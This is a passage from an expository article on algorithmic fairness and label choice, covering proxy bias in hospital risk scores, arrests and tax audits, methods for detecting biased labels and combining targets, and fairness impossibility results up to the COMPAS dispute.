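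The article's abstract gives a much larger figure. If the disparity were remedied, the proportion of Black patients receiving extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model achieved this. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the illnesses that patients turned out to have that year, which would not be available to a model in advance. The 46.5% is therefore better evidence of how unequal patients' health was at the same score than of what a hospital could achieve by changing its label.

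All these figures come from one hospital, but the product's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A trial version with a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%.

The sickest patients may not be the ones who would benefit most from the programme, and benefit is harder to measure than illness. A patient with five conditions who already receives excellent care may gain less than a patient with two who is heading for an avoidable crisis. To measure benefit, a hospital would have to compare what happens to similar patients with and without the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues assume, as the hospitals do, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

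The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health. Doctors have to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the real difference in health would be larger than the study reports. Blood test results and blood pressure readings make it unlikely that the difference comes only from how doctors record diagnoses.

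### Arrests as a proxy for crime

In the hospital case, researchers could check costs against medical records, but courts have no such record of who has committed a crime. The risk assessments judges use are meant to estimate whether someone will reoffend, but their developers train them on arrests or convictions. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and the chance of arrest can depend on where someone lives as well as on what they do.

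Minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find largely by looking for them. Researchers have therefore often tested risk assessments on arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines whether these arrests are a more reliable measure of offending. It uses police records of nearly 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as either Black or white.

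Police arrested 56% of the white offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was widest for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), and narrow for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%). Arrests in these records therefore understated violent offending by Black people relative to white people, which is the opposite of what one would expect from drug arrests.

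Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Across Tennessee, however, the arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders, largely because about half of the state's incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis. Detroit had a similar effect on the figures for Michigan.

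Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Their data contain too little about police effort or witnesses' cooperation to decide between these explanations, and both could be true. They also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race with a statistical model that accounted for the circumstances of each crime. The estimate changed with the sample and sometimes switched direction, so they warn against treating it as the effect of race.

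The records are also incomplete, since they include only crimes known to the police, and some departments may not report incidents that end without an arrest. Victims can also be wrong about an offender. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that arrests always exaggerate crime by the same group. A model trained on drug arrests could overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, while one trained on assault arrests in these states could understate it.

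Arrests also give a misleading comparison between types of crime. On average across the 16 states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders but only 29% of rapes. A model that predicts arrests will therefore greatly underestimate how often sex offenders commit new offences, whatever their race.

### When extra information makes a score worse

When a model predicts a proxy, adding a feature (a piece of information about each person) can improve its predictions of the proxy while making the same score a worse guide to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers therefore can't always rely on their usual assumption that a model should have as much information as possible, since training will give little weight to any feature that doesn't improve predictions.

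Imagine two groups of equal size in which everyone has the same arrest record. One group lives in a heavily policed area, where 30% will reoffend and police will arrest two-thirds of those who do, so 20% will be arrested. The other lives in a lightly policed area, where 40% will reoffend and police will arrest a quarter of those who do, so 10% will be arrested. A model that uses only the arrest record gives everyone a score of 15%. If engineers also give the model each person's area, the scores become 20% for the first group and 10% for the second, which exactly match their arrest rates.

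However, the new scores predict offending less accurately. The original score of 15% was 15 percentage points too low for the first group and 25 too low for the second, so the average squared error was (15² + 25²) / 2 = 425. The new scores are 10 and 30 points too low, for an average of (10² + 30²) / 2 = 500. The new model also ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

An arrest record depends on both a person's behaviour and the amount of policing. Someone in a heavily policed area can be arrested three times after fewer offences than someone whom the police seldom see. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, then among people with the same record, those from the heavily policed area have probably offended less in the past and will probably offend less in future.

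The theorem puts this into a formula. Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the proxy. The simple model predicts Y′ from a set of features X, and the complex model also uses a feature Z. Measuring both by their average squared error on the true outcome,

error of complex model − error of simple model = V − 2C.

V is the amount by which Z reduces the error in predicting the proxy, so it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the complex model's scores and the true outcome among people with the same X, so it measures how far the two move in the same direction. In the example, adding the area reduces the squared error on arrests from 25 to 0, so V is 25. Among people with the same record, scores are 5 points above or below the average and true risks are 5 points on the other side, so C is −25. The squared error on the true outcome therefore grows by V − 2C = 25 + 50 = 75, from 425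 to 500.

This leads to a simple test when the score is linear in Z. Developers should leave Z out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the true outcome.

The test misses some harmful features. V − 2C is positive whenever C is less than half of V, so a feature can do harm even if it points in the right direction. If 36% of people in the heavily policed area and 34% in the other reoffended, adding the area would still raise the squared error, from 401 to 416, because the model would greatly exaggerate a small difference. But the model would now rank the groups correctly, which may be enough for someone who only needs to find the riskiest people.

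More information is still better when the proxy equals the true outcome plus random error unrelated to the features, but it may not be when the proxy has label bias. Developers can calculate from their data how a feature relates to the proxy, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the true outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulated population. The preprint, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), gives the equations:

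offending = β × policing + other causes

arrests = α × policing + γ × offending + other causes

Each person has a level of offending and arrests in two periods, and people who offend more in the first period tend to offend more in the second. The researchers set α and γ to 0.4 and varied β, the link between neighbourhood and behaviour. Adding the neighbourhood improved predictions of later arrests at every value of β they tried, but it worsened predictions of later offending when β was small.

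They then tested two models on data from 25,918 real felony arrests in a large American county. The simple model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simple model did better if people in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, while the complex model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Developers can use these results to see what they would have to believe to justify including the district, though the results cannot establish which assumption is true.

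In most of the 16 states that Fogliato and colleagues studied, police departments where a larger proportion of offenders were Black made arrests in a smaller proportion of violent incidents, and these departments also tended to have more officers per resident. The number of officers would therefore be a poor guide to how likely a violent offence is to lead to an arrest. Developers would need separate evidence for different offences and places.

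In the hospital-cost case, a measure of the true outcome was available. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data that Obermeyer's team had released, which are artificial records designed to resemble the real ones without exposing patients. They trained two models to predict future costs. The complex model used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the simple model used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the simple model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

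The earlier example, in which some patients cost $2,000 per illness and others $1,600, helps explain why. If a model's only input is the number of illnesses each patient has, it gives equally ill patients the same score. Adding past bills would let it distinguish the two groups, which would improve its cost predictions and bring back the unequal treatment.

The comparison does not show exactly what would happen if the manufacturer removed past costs from its product, because the complex model included race, which the product leaves out, and the researchers removed demographic details and past costs together. The result also depends on treating three or more chronic diseases as the true measure of need. Still, the comparison suggests a cheap partial remedy for hospitals that have no health label for training. They could leave out features not directly related to health and check the effect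 on a small group of patients whose health they have assessed properly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this kind of check when collecting the true outcome for everyone would cost too much.

### Detecting a biased label

Gulamali and colleagues propose checking for label bias before building the full model. Their method, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They train it on small samples of patients from each group who have the same label, such as "high cost", and measure how quickly its reconstruction error shrinks as the sample grows. From this curve they calculate a number that reflects how many examples the network needs to learn the group's patterns. If this number differs widely between two groups, the label may be picking out different kinds of patients in each.

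They tested AEquity on the hospital cost problem with 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the difference between the groups was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). Each unit on this scale is a doubling, so one group needed roughly 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. AEquity thus led to the same choice of label as the original study, using about 3% of the available data.

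This is a fairly easy test, since the researchers already knew which label was better. Among low-risk patients, the groups still differed significantly under every label, although the differences were smaller for chronic conditions than for costs. A label can also be poor even when the groups look similar under it. If a hospital's records missed half of all illnesses in both groups, for example, the groups might look just as similar as they would with complete records. Groups can also differ under an accurate label if they tend to have different diseases. AEquity can therefore give reason to suspect a label, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it is wrong and find a better one.

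Another of their tests shows how the method can change the question being asked. In a national health survey, Black and white people looked more alike when the label was death within five years than within one year, so the researchers chose five years. Deaths are usually well recorded, and however similar the groups look, a five-year prediction does not help a doctor who needs to know who may die this year.

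Gulamali and colleagues also use AEquity to decide which group to collect more data from when a model predicts a target less well for some people. In the chest X-ray experiment, this reduced the gap in AU-ROC between Black and white patients for all nine findings, by 29% to 96.5%. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), AU-ROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, however. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), AU-ROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients.

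### Health risk scores since 2019

State officials responded to the hospital study in the month it came out by asking UnitedHealth Group to investigate the findings and show that its algorithm did not discriminate, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU). Obermeyer and colleagues had begun working with the manufacturer, without pay, and hoped to include better measures of health in a future version. The 84% reduction came from an experiment with a new label, so it is not evidence of what hospitals later used.

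Other companies tested their own products. Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells a competing risk model, tested its model for racial bias on Medicare records. Companies have the best access to their own models but also an interest in the outcome, so outside replication is valuable. Gulamali and colleagues cite a rule that the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed to prohibit discrimination through clinical algorithms. Such a rule leaves open how a hospital should check for discrimination, and the cost algorithm shows that the choice of method can greatly affect the result.

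*Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a more recent model for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It compares the model's errors in predicting hospital and emergency visits across racial groups, compares predicted with actual costs for each group, and repeats the analysis without race as a feature. These are sensible checks of whether the model predicts visits and costs equally well for everyone. But the hospital algorithm came close to passing the same comparison of predicted and actual costs, so that comparison cannot show whether patients with the same predicted cost are equally ill.

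## Choosing among several defensible targets

In the hospital case, illness was a better guide to medical need than cost was, but the choice of target for tax audits has no such obvious answer. Suppose an office has time to audit only one of two people. A waiter has a 90% chance of owing $500 more than he declared, and a builder has a 30% chance of owing $20,000 more. A model that predicts whether someone has underpaid will rank the waiter first, while one that predicts how much will rank the builder first, because his expected underpayment is $6,000 (30% of $20,000) and the waiter's is only $450.

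An official could defend either ranking. Auditing 100 people like the waiter would bring in about $45,000 and trouble ten people who owed nothing. Auditing 100 people like the builder would bring in about $600,000 and trouble 70 who owed nothing.

### Predicting who underpaid or by how much

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has used classification models since the 1970s to help decide whom to audit. These models predict a category, here whether someone has underpaid, while regression models predict a quantity, here the amount. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared the two using audits of about 71,900 taxpayers the IRS picked at random for the years 2010 to 2014. Ordinary audits would have been a poor basis for comparison because they cover people the IRS already suspects.

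The classifiers predicted whether a taxpayer owed at least $200 more than declared. The researchers trained the models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model then selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, matching the IRS's average audit rate, or about 1.1 million audits a year. Random forests and gradient boosting are flexible methods that combine many decision trees. Linear discriminant analysis is simpler and closer to what the IRS has traditionally used.

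| Method | What it predicts | Revenue found | Audits that found nothing substantial | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether someone underpaid | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Whether someone underpaid | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Gradient boosting | Whether someone underpaid | $4.05bn | 4.2% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | Amount underpaid | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |
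| Gradient boosting | Amount underpaid | $10.20bn | 20.0% | $0.50bn |

Switching the random forest from classification to regression more than tripled revenue, but it also raised the number of fruitless audits from about 40,000 to about 260,000 a year. The switch brought in roughly $30,000 of extra net revenue for each additional fruitless audit, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that justifies the time and worry these audits cause.

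The target also affected whose returns the models selected. The random forest classifier concentrated on lower-middle and middle earners and chose nobody from the top fifth of incomes. The regression models selected richer people more often, much as the IRS would if it knew in advance what everyone owed. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the people they chose were among those with the largest underpayments.

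The classifier ignored the rich, even though the random audits showed that the share of people who underpay rises with income. Black and colleagues suggest that this is because underpayment by high earners is harder to predict. Suppose every high earner has a 60% chance of having underpaid, while half of middle earners have a 95% chance and the other half a 5% chance. High earners underpay more often on average (60% against 50%), but an office that can audit only the people with the highest scores will choose only middle earners. This would also help explain why the more accurate classifiers raised less money than the simple one, since they were better at finding near-certain cases, which tended to involve small sums.

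The finding bears on the IRS's current plans. *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026) reports the hope that AI will reduce the number of audits that find nothing wrong. The flexible classifiers did reduce that number, but they also raised less revenue and shifted audits away from the rich. Black and colleagues also tried adding fairness constraints to a classifier, but every constraint lowered revenue, whereas changing the target raised it.

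The researchers did not have the IRS's models, so they could not say what caused its pattern of audits. In 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than anyone except people with incomes of nearly $1 million. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) describes a similar pattern today, with middle earners the least likely to be audited. But in the researchers' tests, linear discriminant analysis, the method closest to the IRS's traditional one, mostly selected richer people. The focus on the poor may therefore come from something other than the prediction model.

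### What an audit costs

One possible target is return on investment, the amount recovered per dollar spent on audits. The comparison above fixed the number of audits, but an agency may run out of money first. Suppose that auditing the waiter by letter costs $25 and auditing the builder in person costs $400. The waiter's audit then brings in $18 per dollar spent and the builder's $15. With $40,000, the agency could audit 1,600 people like the waiter and recover $720,000, or 100 people like the builder and recover $600,000. The waiter therefore comes first again under this target.

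Black and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They estimated that the IRS spent an average of $125 million a year on examiners' time, a quarter of what the audits chosen by regression would have cost. They ranked taxpayers by predicted return per dollar spent and selected audits in that order until the $125 million ran out. Nearly all the selected audits were of people with low incomes, whichever model made the predictions. Audits of people in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

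The researchers' method probably makes cheap audits look better than they are. They took costs from ordinary audits, many of which the IRS conducts by letter, but revenue from line-by-line research audits, which are likely to find more than a letter about one tax credit would. They also counted only examiners' time as a cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used comprehensive IRS accounts and found the opposite pattern. It estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, while a dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes brings in $5. Even an agency that cared only about return on investment would have to decide which costs and revenues to count before deciding whom to audit.

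### Which underpayments to look for

People can underpay tax by hiding income or by claiming a credit they are not entitled to, and the IRS has to decide which to pursue. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice strongly affects the racial balance of audits. It estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not use race to select anyone.

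In their 2024 manuscript, they analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and tested their assumptions on records in which people had stated their race. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low-income workers. The credit is "refundable", meaning that the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. Differences in underpayment could not fully explain the gap, because Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

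The IRS designed its main programme for auditing EITC claimants to find overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other targets while keeping the number of audited claimants the same. They trained models to predict either credit overclaims or total underpayment. To separate the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors, they also ranked people by the true amounts, which the IRS could not know in advance.

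| How returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

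Changing the target reversed the gap. The largest underpayments came from people who appeared to qualify for the credit only because they hid substantial business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. A model that predicts overclaims gives them less priority because the credit has a maximum and hidden income does not. It instead prioritises returns that claim a child who does not qualify. The random audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues think family structure is part of the reason. When an unmarried couple live together, one partner cannot claim the other's child, even if both support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married.

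Prediction errors also widened the gap between Black and other claimants, which was 1.08 percentage points when the simulation used true overclaims and 1.75 when it used predicted ones. One possible cause is that the birth certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack information about the father, which makes it harder to check who may claim the child. The researchers found no evidence that choosing between classification and regression had much effect on the racial gap, although in the earlier study that choice greatly affected the incomes of the people selected. A team that has checked how a target affects one group therefore cannot assume it knows the effect on another.

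The IRS has good reasons to look for overclaims. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credits paid out improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaims ahead of other underpayments. Cost is a more serious obstacle to changing the target. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs an average of $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, and the new target would raise the share of audits that go to these more expensive returns from 3% to 93%. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional underpayments found would far exceed the additional cost. In the short term, though, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants.

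Neither target produces equal audit rates. With predicted total underpayment, other claimants would be almost four times as likely as Black claimants to face an audit. Elzayn and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider moving at least partly towards total underpayment, which raises the question of how to weight multiple targets.

### Combining targets in one score

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, propose a way to measure how much such weights matter. Multiplicity means that several models are about equally good but treat some individuals differently. In what they call an index model, engineers predict each target separately, put the predictions on a common scale and take a weighted average:

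index = α₁ × prediction 1 + α₂ × prediction 2 + …

The weights α cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Using a single target is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, a tool for allocating housing to homeless people, similarly combines several targets by adding up the predicted chances that a person will need inpatient mental health care, enter jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times within a year.

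The following invented example has three patients and two places on a hospital programme. The figures show how far each prediction is above the average, in standard deviations.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Predicted illness | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Cleo | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Cleo gets a place whatever the weights. Ana gets the other place if the weight on cost is above about 43%, and Ben gets it if the weight is lower. If Ana is the only member of her ethnic group, the group gets either half the places or none, depending on a weight that the hospital may have chosen without much thought. If there were only one place, Cleo would get it at any weight between 20% and 60%, even though she does not come first on either target.

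For thousands of patients, Watson-Daniels and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each pair of patients, a variable is 1 if the first ranks above the second and 0 otherwise. A solver then finds the weights that give a particular patient the best possible rank and those that give the worst. If the patient would get a place at the best rank but not at the worst, the decision depends on the weights. To find the range of selection rates for a group, the program also records who gets a place, and the solver looks for the weights that give the group the most places and those that give it the fewest. The number of places is fixed, so a group cannot gain just because the programme has expanded.

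The researchers applied this to the artificial hospital records that Obermeyer's team had released, with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as the targets. They searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. These were 5% on total costs, zero on avoidable costs and 95% on chronic conditions. As in the original study, the models differed more in the proportion of Black patients they selected than in how much of the cost or illness they covered. Because nearly all the weight went to chronic conditions, combining the targets probably added little here.

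An index that combines several targets can help more when those targets conflict. In a partly artificial dataset, one target favoured younger patients and another favoured older ones, while members of a protected group were mostly middle-aged. A model trained on either target alone missed many of them, but a weighted average of the two moved middle-aged patients up the ranking.

Decisions can vary even with a single target, because engineers can usually fit many models with almost the same accuracy. Watson-Daniels and colleagues considered every linear model whose squared error was within a small margin of the lowest possible. As they widened the margin, the share of selected patients who would lose their place under at least one of these models levelled off at slightly above 2% when the target was total costs and just above 1% when it was chronic conditions. When they instead varied the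 weights on the three targets, decisions changed for nearly 5% of patients. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two are shares of selected patients and the third is a share of all patients. Still, the choice of target appears to have mattered more than the choice among near-optimal models of one target.

The hospital records are an imperfect test of the method, which Watson-Daniels and colleagues intend for cases where no target is clearly preferable. Earlier work on these patients had shown that cost is a poor measure of need, so when the cost and illness models disagree about someone, the hospital has good reason to rely on the illness model. The tax case might be a better test, since people owe money both when they overclaim credits and when they hide income.

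Watson-Daniels and colleagues also count the patients who, like Cleo, get a place whatever weights are used. When the programme had room for the top 10%, these patients made up more than half of those selected. A hospital can easily justify selecting them. For the remaining places, it could discuss the weights openly or draw lots among the patients whose selection depends on them.

### Making the choice visible

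Managers who never see a model's code may not realise that anyone has chosen a target. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a free online tool meant to show them this choice. The user imagines building a hiring algorithm and sets five sliders to indicate how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint matter in a good employee, then repeats the exercise with different settings.

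The tool applies both definitions to real people's results on cognitive tests. For each definition, it calculates everyone's weighted average score, takes the top 15%, and randomly picks 100 of them to serve as the "good" employees. It then trains a model to find similar people. Charts compare the gender, age, education and nationality of the applicants each model selects, along with the models' error rates for each group.

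Gala and colleagues say that the differences are often stark, though some could come from the random choice of 100 people. The tool also has no data on job performance, so it can show that two definitions favour different applicants, but not which definition would produce better staff. The sliders are a simplification, because employers who use such tests usually point to current employees they consider good. For real use, the researchers suggest asking several managers to name good employees, or combining measures such as length of service and time to promotion and varying their weights. They leave future studies to test whether the tool changes how people think about or build hiring algorithms.

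Lenders have a legal reason to look for alternatives. Under American disparate impact law, a company whose model disadvantages a racial group may have to replace it if a less discriminatory model performs about as well. In their 2023 paper, Black and colleagues describe such a search at Upstart, a consumer finance firm. Upstart agreed in 2020 to an investigation with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants, then tested models with different combinations of features. They found a less discriminatory model, but it was less accurate, and the law is unclear about how much accuracy a company must give up. The search took so long that Upstart had changed its model by the end.

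The investigators varied only the features, but they could also have varied the target, since a lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. The resulting models would be harder to compare, because accuracy at predicting one missed payment is not directly comparable with accuracy at predicting six. The investigators would need a common measure, such as the money the lender eventually loses. The tax researchers could compare classification with regression because they measured both by revenue and fruitless audits. Choosing a measure is also a value judgement, but managers may find lost money easier to discuss than definitions of default.

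### When no target is good enough

All these methods assume that at least one of the targets is worth predicting. Predictive optimisation means deciding about people by ranking them on a predicted outcome, and the argument against it is that some decisions should not be made this way. If that is right, searching for a better target could make a bad system look more respectable.

One argument is that a prediction does not show what would help. The hospital's sickest patients, for example, may not gain the most from its programme, and if the hospital measured that benefit, it might change the programme instead of the ranking.

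Much of the harm can come from what an institution does after the prediction. When the IRS audits someone by letter and gets no satisfactory answer, it generally disallows the claim. Black and colleagues cite a study of Earned Income Tax Credit audits by letter in which up to 75% ended in a finding against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, undeliverable mail or insufficient evidence. Elzayn and colleagues note that people who do not reply may still be entitled to the credit, and that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. The IRS also usually withholds the refund until the audit ends. Choosing a different target would change who receives the letters without making them easier to answer.

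People may also object that the decision is arbitrary. Someone refused a place under one model can fairly ask why the hospital did not use an equally good model that would have selected them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues accept that an organisation may become less willing to use a predictive model for a decision if very few people would be selected by all the reasonable models.

A better target would do more to improve tax audits than bail decisions. Someone's tax debt exists before the audit, a careful audit can usually establish it, and random audits show how often a model is wrong. By contrast, a judge who detains a defendant to prevent a predicted crime will never learn whether that person would have committed it.

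The usual reply is that someone still has to choose, and unaided human judgement is also flawed. The hospital's doctors did little to correct the bias in the scores. Human decisions are also harder to examine. Elzayn and colleagues are confident that the IRS does not treat otherwise identical EITC claimants differently because of race, since the selection is largely automatic and race is not an input. They cannot rule out such differences in treatment for higher earners, whose selection may be less automated. Researchers can also rerun a model with a new target and see who gains and who loses, which they cannot do with an examiner's intuition.

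Instead of using a model or unaided human judgement, an institution can use a simple published rule, draw lots, or pay for enough places that it no longer needs a ranking. Each has drawbacks. Random audits, for example, would treat everyone alike but find less unpaid tax, and extra places cost money. A fair assessment of a model would compare it with these options as well as with human judgement. Research offers little help with this so far. In their 2023 survey of work on fairness, Black and colleagues found that few researchers had studied how to formulate a problem or whether to build a model at all.

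The reply also holds only if people can find out what the model predicts and how well it works. The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential. In 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact AI systems that help the IRS select cases. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, two had no documented impact assessment and four had no documented data quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. The IRS agreed to complete the missing assessments by November 2026.

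## Fairness criteria as part of the objective

An institution that has chosen a target may still object to how its model treats different groups. It can then change the objective to require the model to meet a fairness criterion as well as predict accurately. A fairness criterion is a numerical condition on scores, errors or decisions across groups, such as equal false positive rates. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, and a model that meets one often violates another.

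### Constraints and penalties

A constraint rules out any model that breaks the criterion. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, write one for a court that must decide which defendants to detain before trial. For two groups, the court looks for the rule d that maximises

E[Y × d(X)] − c × E[d(X)]

subject to

E[d(X) | Y = 0, group A] = E[d(X) | Y = 0, group B].

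X is what the court knows about a defendant, and d(X) is 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released and 0 otherwise. E means the average over all defendants, and the vertical bar means "among". The cost of detaining one person is c, measured in violent crimes prevented. The first line is therefore the benefit of detention minus its cost. The constraint requires that, among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, the court detains the same proportion of each group, so the false positive rates are equal. Other constraints would require equal detention rates overall, or equal rates among defendants with the same number of past convictions.

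A penalty allows the model to break the criterion at a price. Developers could, for example, minimise

prediction error + λ × |FPR_A − FPR_B|

where FPR_A and FPR_B are the two groups' false positive rates, the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, and λ is a number the developers choose. If λ is zero, the difference between the groups has no effect on training. A very large λ has much the same effect as a constraint.

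For the court's problem, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule is always a cutoff on risk, but that the cutoff usually differs by group. Without the constraint, the court would detain everyone whose probability of committing a violent crime is at least c. To equalise error rates, it might detain white defendants at a risk of 10% and Black defendants only at 20%. Equal error rates therefore usually require treating equally risky people differently because of their race, and government decisions based on race are suspect under American constitutional law.

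### Why the criteria conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses one equation to show why a tool usually cannot meet every fairness criterion. The equation relates the base rate p, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome.

In a group of N people, the outcome is true for pN, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. A PPV of 0.8, for instance, means two wrong flags for every eight correct ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is false gives

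FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If the PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
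| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8, a court would need a tool that misses 80% of that group's reoffenders instead of 20%. The court could instead raise the second group's rate to 20% by flagging 160 harmless people rather than 40, but a flag would then be right 80% of the time in the first group and only 50% in the second. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPV differ may be the best choice in some cases, and points out that a court could do this by using different cutoffs for different groups.

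*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for probability scores. Three fairness conditions can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

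A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let a be the average score of people for whom the outcome is true, and b the average for everyone else. Then

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a and b are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of p only when a is 1 and b is 0, meaning that prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any method of producing scores, including human judgement.

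When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but a useful model may still fail to. Giving everyone the same score would meet them, but it would not help a court decide whom to release. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. Applying the same cutoff to both groups gave that group a higher detention rate and false positive rate.

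### The dispute over COMPAS

These results appeared during an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, which its maker, Northpointe, denied.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The table covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

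| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
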